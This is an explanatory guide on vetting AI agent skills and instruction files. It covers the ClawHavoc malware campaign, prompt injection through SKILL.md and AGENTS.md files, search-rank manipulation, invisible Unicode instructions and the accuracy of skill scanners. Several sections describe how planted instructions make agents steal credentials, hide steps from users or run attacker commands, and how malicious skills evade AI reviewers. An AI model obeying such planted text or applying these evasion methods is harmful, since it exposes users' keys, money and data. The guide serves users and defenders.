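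A skill can be malicious even if its high download count is real. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* describes a very popular ClawHub skill called "Twitter". Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password found that a component it required led, in several steps, to an infostealer for Apple computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills found by the security company Zenity.

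GitHub stars also apply to a whole repository, which may contain many skills and other software, so a new skill can appear beside stars that people gave before it existed. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 21.4% of the skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, compared with 19.3% of skills overall. Flags are weak evidence of malice, but these figures provide no evidence that skills in heavily starred repositories are safer.

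The most popular skills may be an exception. In February 2026, Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. That is some reason to prefer a skill from the very top of an established list, provided the user installs the original and not a copy. The campaign AIR discovered relied on copies of popular skills, with names such as "ponytail-improved".

### Search rank and the agent's choice

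An attacker can also raise a skill's position in search results by changing its text. Many registries use a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rank skills by how close their numbers are to those of the user's query. Saha and colleagues tested this attack on 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories, such as email and travel. They added about 20 tokens (roughly 1% of the file's length) to each SKILL.md, chosen to bring its numbers closer to those of a likely query.

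The researchers then ranked each altered skill against the top 20 in its category. A typical skill would land in the top ten about half the time and in the top three about 15% of the time. The altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. When the researchers chose the added words using a different ranking model from the one they were trying to influence, the top-ten figure fell to between 50% and 62%, so some of those attempts had little or no effect. The added text can look odd enough for a reader to notice, as in one travel skill where it was a string of disconnected words about languages, quizzes and country flags.

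Real registries also consider popularity. The researchers modelled ClawHub's ranking with this formula:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, early downloads raise the score most. ClawHub skills in a random sample of 3,000 averaged 579 downloads. Going from zero to 579 raises the score as much as going from 579 to about 336,000. Faking a few hundred downloads would therefore help a new skill far more than an established one. With an average download count, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they did so in 94% of cases when the competing skills were brand new, and in 40% after an hour.

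Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment where models preferred a reworded skill 77.6% of the time, the researchers had added only one sentence to its description, and all four models showed the bias. Exaggerated claims about the skill's abilities and assertive instructions to use it worked best. Claims that the skill was trustworthy or actively maintained also helped, even though the models had no evidence for them. An agent's recommendation therefore partly repeats the skill author's advertising, and a user who lets the agent find and install skills by itself loses the chance to check the source.

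### Security badges

The meaning of a badge depends on what the marketplace does with a bad result. Saha and colleagues built a local copy of ClawHub's review process and submitted 94 skills, each with one plainly malicious instruction. The process marked all of them as suspicious or malicious. But under a policy like ClawHub's, a "malicious" verdict blocks a skill while a "suspicious" one only adds a warning, so about 32% of the skills would have stayed available.

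Changes to the text made the process much less effective. When the researchers rewrote the instructions in ordinary business language, 73.9% of the skills avoided a "malicious" verdict. When they presented the harmful steps as items on a completion checklist, 66.3% did. Every skill avoided the verdict when the instruction came late in a long file, because the reviewing model read only the beginning. Trying to persuade the reviewing model to give a favourable verdict worked much less well. ClawHub's current process may behave differently from the copy, but these results are a reason to treat a "suspicious" label as seriously as a block until someone has examined the skill. A clean label on a very long file may cover only part of it.

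Attackers have also obtained clean labels outside experiments. In AIR's look-alike campaign, one malicious skill was still on skills.sh in late November 2026 with passing marks from three audits. In its own test, AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. That skill reportedly reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

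### Checks that still help

The easiest check is whether the user needs the package at all. If the agent can already do the task, a skill that adds a few tips offers little benefit for the risk. A package she uses once and forgets also stays installed, and a later update may change it.

If she does need one, she can start from the maker's own website or documentation, which will usually link to any official skill, rather than searching the marketplace. She can then compare the full address, including the account name, with the one in the listing. This protects her against look-alike names and faked popularity, but not if someone has broken into the maker's account. If the listing's GitHub link forwards to an account with a different name, an attacker may be able to take over the old name, so she should install from the new address or not at all. She should also check whether she already has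 a skill with the same name, since the new one might replace it.

It is also worth spending a few minutes checking whether a skill's purpose matches the rest of the repository's code and documentation, as Holzbauer and colleagues did. A database skill, for example, makes sense in the repository of the database's developers but needs an explanation in an unrelated one. The project's age, size and popularity were less useful, because repositories with flagged skills were similar on those measures to a random selection of others.

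The access a package requests should fit its task. Jake Moore, an adviser at ESET, recommends watching out for tools that request broad access to files or credentials for a simple job, and for tools spread by hype instead of through official sources. A skill for resizing pictures has no obvious need for an email password. A skill that doesn't request such access may still be unsafe, because it can use whatever access the agent already has.

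A required download from somewhere else is one of the clearest warning signs, especially if the file comes from an unknown site or in a password-protected archive, which scanners can't open. Snyk's scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills (about 434), including all 76 that Snyk confirmed as malicious. At least one in six skills with a suspicious download was therefore malicious, compared with about one in 50 overall. This comparison probably overstates how reliable the sign is, because Snyk's reviewers worked from skills that the scanner had already flagged. Most skills with such a download may still be harmless, but users have good reason not to install one unless they can find out what the file is and who made it.

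## Reading a package before installing it

A skill is mostly text, so a user can read it before her agent does. Many documented malicious skills contain passages that look wrong to someone who knows what to look for. ClawHavoc, the best-known campaign on ClawHub, used nearly the same passage in hundreds of skills.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, Koi (2026), which sells controls over the software employees install, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his OpenClaw assistant and validated every finding himself. They identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics. Koi named that group ClawHavoc.

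Each skill offered something ordinary, such as cryptocurrency prices or summaries of YouTube videos. The "Prerequisites" section of its documentation said the skill needed a helper program with an official-sounding name, openclaw-agent. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and open it with a password given in the instructions. Mac users had to copy a line from a text-sharing website and paste it into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands.

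The Mac line displayed an official-looking installer address that did nothing. It then decoded a scrambled string into a command that fetched a script from the attacker's server, and that script downloaded and started the final program. Koi identified the program as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, adds that the program opened a fake dialog box asking for the Mac's password. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

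Antiy describes the scheme as tricking users into downloading the malware themselves, while Unit 42 describes the same kind of passage as an instruction to the agent. Either can happen, because an agent with OpenClaw's default settings can run such a command without asking for approval.

The fake step was easy to miss because, according to Antiy, the attackers surrounded it with 500 to 700 lines of documentation about features and use cases, probably written by AI. Antiy also thinks many early OpenClaw users were engineers, who were so used to installing extra components that one more didn't worry them. VirusTotal examined a typical case, a "Yahoo Finance" skill that contained almost no code. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the harm came from the steps it asked people to follow.

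The attackers chose topics with many potential victims. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency wallets and trading, 57 for YouTube, 29 with names close to "clawhub" and 28 advertised as tools for keeping the user's software up to date.

Two accounts published most of the malicious packages. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. By February 5, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Of these, hightower6eu had published 677 (57%) and one other account had published 390 (33%).

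Antiy found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history. News reports often give that number as the size of ClawHavoc, but it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed and some that Koi considered separate from the campaign. Koi's own count reached 824 on February 16, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The new finds included fake security scanners.

Neither company reports how many people ran the fake step. Sixty packages that were still available when Antiy published its findings had 14,285 downloads in total. Download counts can be inflated, though, and downloading one of these skills did no harm until someone followed the setup instructions.

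The same trick was still in use months later, on May 17, when an account published two assistants for users of the financial charting site TradingView. Both had the same kind of prerequisite, with a new server and a different infostealer. Unit 42, whose parent company now sells Koi's product, found that ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Anyone who knew the ClawHavoc pattern could have rejected both.

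### Programs already in the folder

Some malicious skills include the program they run, so they don't need to download it. The fake "improved" skills that AIR discovered in November 2026 contained a renamed copy of the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When a skill ran the updater, the updater loaded a malicious component that the attacker had put in the same folder. ThreatRoundup reports that 487 public repositories still contained these files on November 26, 413 of them copies of other repositories.

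A valid signature on one program doesn't cover the files next to it. Users can't read a compiled program in a text editor, but they can ask why a skill that gives programming advice would need one.

### Steps that don't fit the task

A skill can do its advertised job and still be malicious. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a weather skill, evilweather, that offered a one-line command for trying it out. The first half displayed the weather in London, and the second half added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for remote logins. The command also suppressed error messages, so the user would see a normal forecast whether or not the attack had worked. VirusTotal considers the skill a proof of concept, and the key would be useful only on a computer that accepts remote logins.

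Another skill, better-polymarket, looked up odds on a prediction market. Its main script had more than 460 lines of working code, and one of them gave the attacker a live command prompt on the user's computer. Koi thought the line ran when someone searched for a market, but VirusTotal traced it to a function called "warmup", which ran as soon as the script started, even if the agent was only opening the help text. Just testing the skill would therefore have started the attack.

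Malicious written instructions usually give the harmful step a harmless name. *MalSkillBench* gives examples in which reading passwords is labelled "authentication setup" and collecting files is labelled "context synchronization". In *Beyond source code*, Google threat researchers Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a skill that sent keys and settings files to an outside address under the label "maintenance". Its instructions also told the agent to hide this from the user, supposedly to avoid confusing them about security. A legitimate skill rarely has a reason to keep the user uninformed, so an instruction like that is enough to reject a package.

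Vague descriptions are also suspicious, because almost any behavior fits them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 83 malicious skills, including one that offered help with "system administration tasks". Its script stole a login key, recorded keystrokes, mined cryptocurrency, downloaded more malware and let the attacker run commands. Of the 83 skills, 37.3% combined several kinds of attack, so a reader who finds one bad step should assume there are others.

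Some skills are designed to change how the agent behaves in general. VirusTotal found one called wake-up that invited agents into a "collective consciousness". It told them to recruit other agents, kept a tally of recruits and had them contact its server every four hours for new instructions. This may have been an art project, but whoever ran the server could have sent the agents any instructions. A related skill, devinism, added reminders to files that the agent loads every time it starts.

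### Requests for keys and wallets

Credentials are a common target. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 malicious skills with innocent cover stories and found that 35 of them (43%) were built mainly to steal passwords and other secrets. A ClawHub skill called rankaj used a simple method. It fetched real weather data, but it also read the file where OpenClaw users keep their keys for AI services, which a weather skill doesn't need, and sent the contents to an outside address.

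Other requests are harder to judge. ESET describes a skill that uses Google's Gemini model to rate video quality. The skill needs a Gemini key, and the current version doesn't misuse it, but a later version could secretly send it elsewhere. The user can limit the damage by creating a separate key with a low spending cap.

An attacker can sometimes collect credentials without asking for them. One of the 82 skills was presented as a stock analysis tool, and its whole attack was a single configuration line that routed traffic through the attacker's server. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two similar settings files for Claude Code, which would have sent everything the user typed and every file the agent read to an unknown company instead of Anthropic. One of the files also turned off error reports and cost warnings. Anyone reviewing a package should therefore check any line that changes the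 address of the AI service.

A skill that asks for a wallet's private key or recovery phrase is much riskier than one that asks for prices or a public address, because anyone with the private key can move the money. Unit 42 mentions a group of trading skills that sent users' private keys to an attacker through Telegram.

### Fraud without malware

In some cases the agent itself carries out the fraud, using access the user gave it. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill called letssendit that had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool for a new token's launch. The pool was the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token at its lowest price before giving the agents their share. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real interest and push the price up, letting the operator sell at a profit.

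The folder contained no virus, and the payments were among the skill's advertised features. Unit 42 worked out the scheme from the instructions and doesn't report how much anyone lost. The money-radar skill, which steered financial advice towards its publisher's referral links, also contained no malware. In both cases, a reader could have noticed the problem by asking who earns money when the agent follows the instructions.

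ESET lists less clear-cut cases. One developer published a skill that charged the user for each run but only displayed "Feature under implementation". A service called CreditClawAI gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance. The user may want this, but the service's author could later redirect purchases to themselves. A skill that can spend money needs a spending limit that its author can't change.

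### Text hidden from reviewers

A file can contain text that a model reads but a person doesn't see. Web pages that display a formatted SKILL.md usually leave out its comments, which are visible in the raw file. Liu and colleagues also checked comments when they searched for malicious skills.

Invisible characters are harder to find because a text editor may not show them either. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but have no visible shape. *Scary Agent Skills*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the problem by adding an invisible instruction to a skill that OpenAI publishes on secure programming. The instruction was to print a phrase and run a command, and Claude Code did both with automatic approval of commands turned on.

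When the blogger repeated the test on February 10, 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. Claude's web version had no such protection at the time. A search of ClawHub and OpenAI's collection found invisible characters but no malicious instructions. Most of the characters were legitimate parts of emoji. A long unbroken run of tag characters is much more suspicious, and the blogger's free scanner flags any run of more than ten.

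By October 2026, VirusTotal was reporting malicious skills that hid instructions from reviewers, so the risk is no longer confined to demonstrations.

Attackers can also hide text by making a file too big for many scanners to check. Unit 42 describes a skill called omnicogg whose README file, a document that introduces a project, had a malicious command at the top followed by 22 megabytes of filler. A person who opened the file would see the command immediately, and the file's size would also be a reason for suspicion.

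### Instruction files in repositories and downloads

Agents also follow instructions in files that nobody installed as a package. Many programming agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat it as standing instructions for the project. *When Your Repo Starts Talking* (Abutbul, 2025) reports that VS Code's chat assistant adds this file to every request. In the paper's demonstration, a malicious AGENTS.md made the assistant email internal data outside the company during ordinary work.

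Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra divide the files that affect a programming agent into four groups, and a reader needs to ask a different question about each group.

| What the file does | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Executes | A task file that an editor may run when someone opens the project | What starts automatically, and what it downloads |
| Instructs | AGENTS.md or SKILL.md | Whether every step fits the project |
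| Connects | Settings for tool servers, permissions and the AI service | Which outside addresses receive data |
| Extends | An extension for an editor or browser | Who publishes it, and what it can read |

Files that execute are dangerous even if no AI reads them. In March 2026, someone submitted a task file from a folder called "coding-challenge" to VirusTotal. Opening the project in an editor such as VS Code could download and run code hosted on GitHub. The code resembled code used in campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea, in which attackers lure IT workers by posing as recruiters or setting technical tests. Antivirus programs didn't detect the file for several days.

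Instruction files take effect only when an agent follows them, and they can look like routine project rules. Backslash Security showed this with an AGENTS.md file whose "Project Standards" included an instruction to copy the user's cloud credentials to another file before every task. Codex was running in a mode that doesn't stop for approval, and when the user asked it only to say hello, it copied the credentials first.

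In October 2026, attackers tried the technique on a real user. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file that the company, which sells protection for AI agents, found in a customer's Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It included a step near the end to install a malicious software package, supposedly to prepare the tools for the job. Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran.

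The company couldn't determine how the file got there, but it showed that a website can save such a file on a visitor's computer without a click. In its tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of its customers had started a programming agent in the Downloads folder at some point. David (2026) advises in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* never to start an agent in that folder or any other that the user doesn't control. This takes little effort and works even if the user doesn't notice the file.

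A repository that is clean when someone reads it can also acquire a malicious instruction file later. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an NVIDIA demonstration in which a component of a project wrote a new AGENTS.md during a routine build step. The file contained a claim of "absolute authority" over later instructions and made Codex add five-minute delays to the user's program. It is therefore worth checking for new instruction files after building an unfamiliar project.

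Agents searching for a new skill may find malicious repositories and suggest them to the user. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT did this in tests by the browser company Island, though in some runs Claude noticed the malicious code and refused to recommend it.

### An order for reading

The package should not run while the user is inspecting it. She can download the folder without installing it and keep it outside the folders where her agent looks for skills. She can then read the files in a plain text editor, since a programming editor might run a task file when it opens the folder.

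She also shouldn't ask an agent that approves its own commands to review the package. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked Claude Code and Codex, running in that mode, to check software for security problems. The agents could end up running the attacker's code on the user's computer. A chat assistant without tools can explain a confusing script more safely, although text in the script could still mislead it.

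The following order starts with what is quickest to read:

1. **Description.** Before opening anything else, write down what the skill should need for its stated job. A weather skill needs a place name and a weather service. Be wary of descriptions that are very vague or tell the agent to use the skill for everything.
2. **Body.** Read SKILL.md to the end, including setup and troubleshooting. Look for downloads, commands to paste, orders to keep something from the user, and steps the agent must take before every task.
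3. **Links.** List each outside address and its purpose. Pay particular attention to addresses from which the agent fetches instructions or programs.
4. **Scripts.** Check which files each script reads and where it sends data. Scrambled text, password-protected archives and compiled programs are reasons to stop unless there is a convincing explanation.
5. **Hooks and settings.** Look for anything that starts automatically, changes the address of the AI service or edits files outside the skill's own folder.
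6. **Requested access.** Compare what the skill uses with the list from the first step, and ask about every difference.

Unit 42 recommends reading the source files line by line and checking every outside connection against the documentation. This is realistic for a short skill, but few people will do it for a long one.

Rare behaviours in a skill justify a much closer look than common ones. ESET scanned more than 60,000 skills and found that 33% communicated over the internet without restrictions and 23% ran commands. Only 2.4% changed the computer's security rules for scripts, and fewer than 1% sent collected data to an outside destination.

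A hypothetical skill called tide-times looks up high and low tide at a harbour, and its description says so in one sentence. The 40-line body tells the agent to ask for a harbour and a date, run a script and show the result. The user has to create a free key on the tide service's website, and both links in the file lead to that website. The script sends the key, the harbour and the date to the service and does nothing else. The package has no hooks.

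This skill uses the network and asks for a key, but both are on the list the user would have written beforehand. The key gives access only to tide tables, so losing it would do her little harm. She could reasonably install the skill.

A hypothetical package called invoice-sorter renames invoices by date and supplier. According to its description, agents should also use it first for any task involving files. Most of the 400-line body is sensible advice about file names. Two-thirds of the way down, a section on "workspace synchronisation" has the agent run a second script before the first task and leave that script out of the summary "for brevity". The package also links to "current naming rules" on a personal website.

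The renaming script is harmless. The second script sends the agent's settings file to an undocumented address, and a hook runs it at the start of every session. Renaming files requires neither the network nor the agent's settings. The author may have an innocent explanation, such as a clumsy attempt at a backup feature, but the user doesn't need to find out, because she can ask her agent to rename the invoices without the skill.

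### What reading cannot catch

Attackers write long documents because people miss things in them. People also miss malicious instructions that sound like normal work. Skila AI reports on ReadSecBench, a set of 500 README files with malicious instructions written to look like standard setup steps. Fifteen experienced developers reviewed such files. None identified the attacks, and more than half flagged nothing. AI agents carried out the instructions in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen people is a small sample, but the result suggests that technical experience alone isn't much protection.

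In the invoice example, the instruction to omit a step from the summary reveals the attack. A more careful attacker would leave out that instruction, call the second script a backup and mention its address in the documentation. The reader would then face the same problem as with the backup line in the PowerPoint skill.

Reading a package also covers only the files it contains. A skill may name a component that it installs from a public registry, and the name doesn't show what the component's code does. Linked pages are also outside the package, and their content can change after a check. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test in which a security firm's skill passed every check before the firm replaced the page the skill linked to.

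## Scanning packages and interpreting the result

Nobody can read every package in a marketplace of tens of thousands, so marketplaces and security companies use scanners. Scanners can also find things a reader would miss, such as invisible characters or a file identical to known malware. But the user often sees only one word, such as "pass" or "suspicious". The reliability of that result depends on how often the scanner is wrong and how common malicious packages are where the user found the package.

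### How scanners work

The oldest method is to compare files with known malware. The scanner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and looks it up in a database. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so a lookup finds only exact copies. Antivirus programs also search for signatures, which are characteristic fragments that can survive small changes. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines and web-address reputation services, according to Koc and colleagues. Comparing files with known malware rarely raises a false alarm, but it works best on malware already identified and is little use against an attack written in ordinary sentences, like the backup line in the PowerPoint skill.

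Rule-based scanners search code and text for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. They can catch new malware that behaves in a familiar way. But because the rules don't depend on a package's purpose, they may also flag a legitimate password manager.

Other scanners give the package to a language model and ask whether its contents fit its stated purpose. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) page shows one such review, of a skill advertised as a security tool. The skill requested an API key, and its documentation described the use of VirusTotal and a sandbox, but its code ran only simple local checks and exempted itself from them. The model labelled the skill suspicious because of this mismatch, which a search for known malware would not have found. However, the model is usually given only the package, and text in the package can mislead it.

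The fourth method is to run the package on an isolated machine and record what it does. If a script described as "maintenance" sends a key to an outside server, the recording will include the connection, however well the author disguised the code. But the recording covers only one run, so it can miss code that waits for a trigger, and it won't reveal a biased recommendation. Running every package also takes time, and many scanners don't do it. ClawHub states that its reviewing system, ClawScan, doesn't execute the skills it examines.

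### ClawHub's checks

When the first wave of malicious skills arrived in early 2026, almost anyone could publish on ClawHub without prior review. In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. ClawHub packs each skill's files into one archive, looks up the archive's hash on VirusTotal, and uploads the archive if VirusTotal has not already analysed it. Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature based on Google's Gemini model, then examines the whole package, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what the skill does.

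Under the February rules, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight classified as benign, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned all active skills every day. OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". Masterhacks' *OpenClaw integra escaneo de VirusTotal para detectar habilidades maliciosas en ClawHub* adds that OpenClaw also let signed-in users report suspicious skills.

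Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including money-radar and letssendit. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening.

The current process, described in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, combines several scanners. NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G look for risks in a skill's instructions, and VirusTotal looks for malware. ClawScan uses their findings, along with the package's files and declared permissions, to assess whether the package's capabilities are disclosed and fit its purpose. Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects skills that contain them.

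The user sees a status and a risk level. OpenClaw defines "Pass" as no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means the user should read the findings, though the package may be legitimate. "Warn" means there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means the user shouldn't install the package. "Pending" and "Error" mean there is no completed audit, so neither counts as a pass. The risk level describes how much power the package has when it works as intended, so a legitimate tool for publishing posts can have a medium risk level.

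Publishers must follow rules about their listings as well as their code. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans disguised installation commands, undeclared demands for private keys, payment tools without clear human approval, and faked download counts. New releases may stay unavailable until review finishes, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. A plugin whose name includes an organisation's name must come from an account that controls that name.

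ClawHub's staff can hide or delete a listing, block downloads and ban the publisher, and they don't promise a warning first. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that publishers can appeal a ban and that staff can lift a hold if it was a false alarm. Users can report malicious or misleading listings to ClawHub, but they should report ordinary security flaws to the skill's author, because ClawHub doesn't fix other people's code.

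Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published ClawHub's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of May 31. ClawScan had labelled 206 of them malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%). VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 7%, but SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the suspicious ones. The difference isn't surprising, since the two tools look for different things. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the final verdicts were also automated. Users may well stop reading warnings that appear on more than a third of skills.

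### MalSkillBench

To measure how often scanners are right, researchers need packages already known to be malicious or benign. *MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026, provides 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. The team created the other 3,214 by having a language model add known kinds of attack to copies of ordinary skills.

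To check that these additions had an effect, the researchers installed each skill in an isolated container with a real programming agent and gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, they recorded the agent's network connections, file accesses and program launches. A skill qualified if the recording contained an expected sign of the attack, such as contact with a particular server, or if a second language model was confident that the attack had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 qualified. Two researchers then reviewed a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

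The verification is weaker for attacks made only of instructions. These attacks left no trace in the system records, so the labels depend on the agent's answers and the second model's judgement of them. A skill also qualified if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused it, so for this group the label means that the skill contained a recognisable attack, which may not have succeeded.

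The team tested 12 scanner configurations, including the six below. Benign skills contain neither code attacks nor instruction attacks, so each scanner has only one false-alarm rate. The paper doesn't give separate detection rates for code and instruction attacks for Snyk and VirusTotal.

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Code attacks caught | Instruction attacks caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
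|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | – | – | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | – | – | 0.1% |

The scanners that used language models caught far more attacks, but they also flagged many benign skills that install helper programs, run commands or ask for keys. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a scanner can distinguish malicious skills from benign ones. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector that wasn't designed for skills, flagged all 3,944 malicious skills in the test, but also all 4,000 benign ones.

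Attacks that put biased or false content into an agent's answers were especially hard to detect. Tencent's scanner caught 35.8% of them and the language-model version of Cisco's caught 32.1%, although Sentry's caught more than 91% of every type of attack. The money-radar skill, with its referral links, was a real attack on an agent's answers.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from ClawHub, catching 87.9%. Most were malware installers, often using a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these installers. It caught only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly. The researchers had found many of the 703 through public reports, so antivirus companies may have had time to add them to their databases. The detection rate is probably lower on the day an attacker publishes a new skill.

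VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is probably also understated. The benign skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. The researchers did not check all 4,000 individually, so a few of the "false" alarms could be correct.

### What an alert means

Suppose a scanner catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones. No scanner in the table does this well on both measures. It would be natural to think that a skill flagged by this scanner is 97% likely to be malicious. The true figure depends on *p*, the share of all scanned skills that are malicious:

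share of flagged skills that are malicious = 0.97*p* / (0.97*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The numerator counts the malicious skills the scanner flags, and the denominator adds the benign skills it flags by mistake. The table below applies the formula to two counts from earlier in 2026. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two marketplaces, and Koi found 341 among 2,857 during the attacks on ClawHub.

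| | 157 malicious in 98,380 (0.16%) | 341 malicious in 2,857 (11.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 152 | 331 |
| Benign skills flagged | 1,964 | 50 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | about 7% | about 87% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger collection has so many benign skills that even 2% of them far outnumber the malicious ones. A scanner with more false alarms does much worse there. With Sentry's rates from *MalSkillBench*, only about one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious.

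Even a 7% chance that a flagged skill is malicious is a good reason not to install it if it could steal every password on the computer. That is about 45 times the chance before the scan, and a user usually loses little by rejecting a legitimate skill. The choice is harder for a marketplace, because deleting everything the scanner flagged in the larger collection would remove about 13 legitimate skills for each malicious one. It makes sense to have people review the flagged skills first.

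Other evidence changes the starting probability. An alert is more worrying when the skill comes from a new account and asks for a password-protected download than when a well-known company's website links to the skill. The details of the finding may be enough to decide, for example if the scanner reports that a calendar skill also reads saved passwords.

### What a clean result means

The same assumed scanner would pass about five malicious skills in the larger collection, or one in every 20,000 it passed. In Koi's sample, about one in 240 of those it passed would be malicious. A clean result greatly reduces the risk in both cases, but only because the assumed scanner misses so few malicious skills.

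The result is very different with VirusTotal's overall rates in *MalSkillBench*. In the larger collection, a clean result would lower the chance that a package is malicious only from about one in 630 to one in 800. If attackers mostly used the methods in the 703 skills from ClawHub, the chance would fall to about one in 5,000. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore good evidence that a package doesn't contain known malware, but weak evidence that its instructions are safe.

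*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and marked those with a definite concern that warranted human review. The scanner that used a language model had flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers marked, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. The reviewers also found such a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

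The 24% includes skills that the reviewers flagged for privacy or money problems that could come from carelessness, so it isn't the share of clean-looking skills that are malicious. The sample may not be typical of the whole registry because it represented only 276 skills whose current files matched an archived copy from March.

Clean results from several scanners are better evidence than a clean result from one, but by less than it seems, because the scanners may miss the same malicious skills. If two scanners each missed 3% of malicious skills, 0.09% would get past both if their errors were independent, but 3% would if they missed the same skills. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined four scanners' reports on 386 skills listed on both ClawHub and skills.sh. About 80% of the risk mechanisms reported for a skill appeared in only one scanner's report.

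One of these skills created voice messages and passed an access token to a script in a way that could expose it. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity problem and recommended blocking the skill. The other three scanners passed the skill without reporting the token problem. A user who followed the majority could have dismissed the only report of it.

The scanners also use different names for the same problem, so two alerts may describe one issue. In a second set of malicious skills, Cisco's scanner classified an installation command as a "supply chain attack", and another scanner classified it as "data exfiltration". Gao and colleagues matched the reports by category, so some of the 80% may reflect differences in naming rather than in what the scanners found.

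Deliberate evasion has defeated current scanners at high rates in published tests, and AIR's fake skill got past several. Attackers can also split harm across several skills that each look harmless. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) identifies this as a blind spot of checking skills one at a time.

Scanner makers reply that screening still removes known and careless attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for Snyk, argue that marketplaces could keep out a very large class of today's malicious skills by holding every skill with a critical finding for manual review. Snyk's three critical detectors each caught between 90% and 100% of the 76 skills the company had confirmed as malicious, but the test was easy because its scanner had already flagged all 76. The researchers caution that running the detectors doesn't guarantee security.

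*MalSkillBench* provides some independent support for this argument. Snyk's scanner caught only 28.7% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, but 77.2% of those from ClawHub. Real attackers had mostly reused a few simple methods, so a scanner that blocks those methods protects many people. But that protection depends on the marketplace applying such checks reliably, and ClawHub's audit did not do so with the TradingView assistants.

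### Running a scan at home

A user can also scan a downloaded package before she installs it, which is most useful when the marketplace shows no result. OpenClaw offers a tool, listed on pkg.go.dev, that runs several scanners on a local folder. She should check which parts of the scan actually ran. SkillSpector, for example, runs without a language model if she hasn't set up access to one, and a clean result is then weaker evidence that the skill's written instructions are safe.

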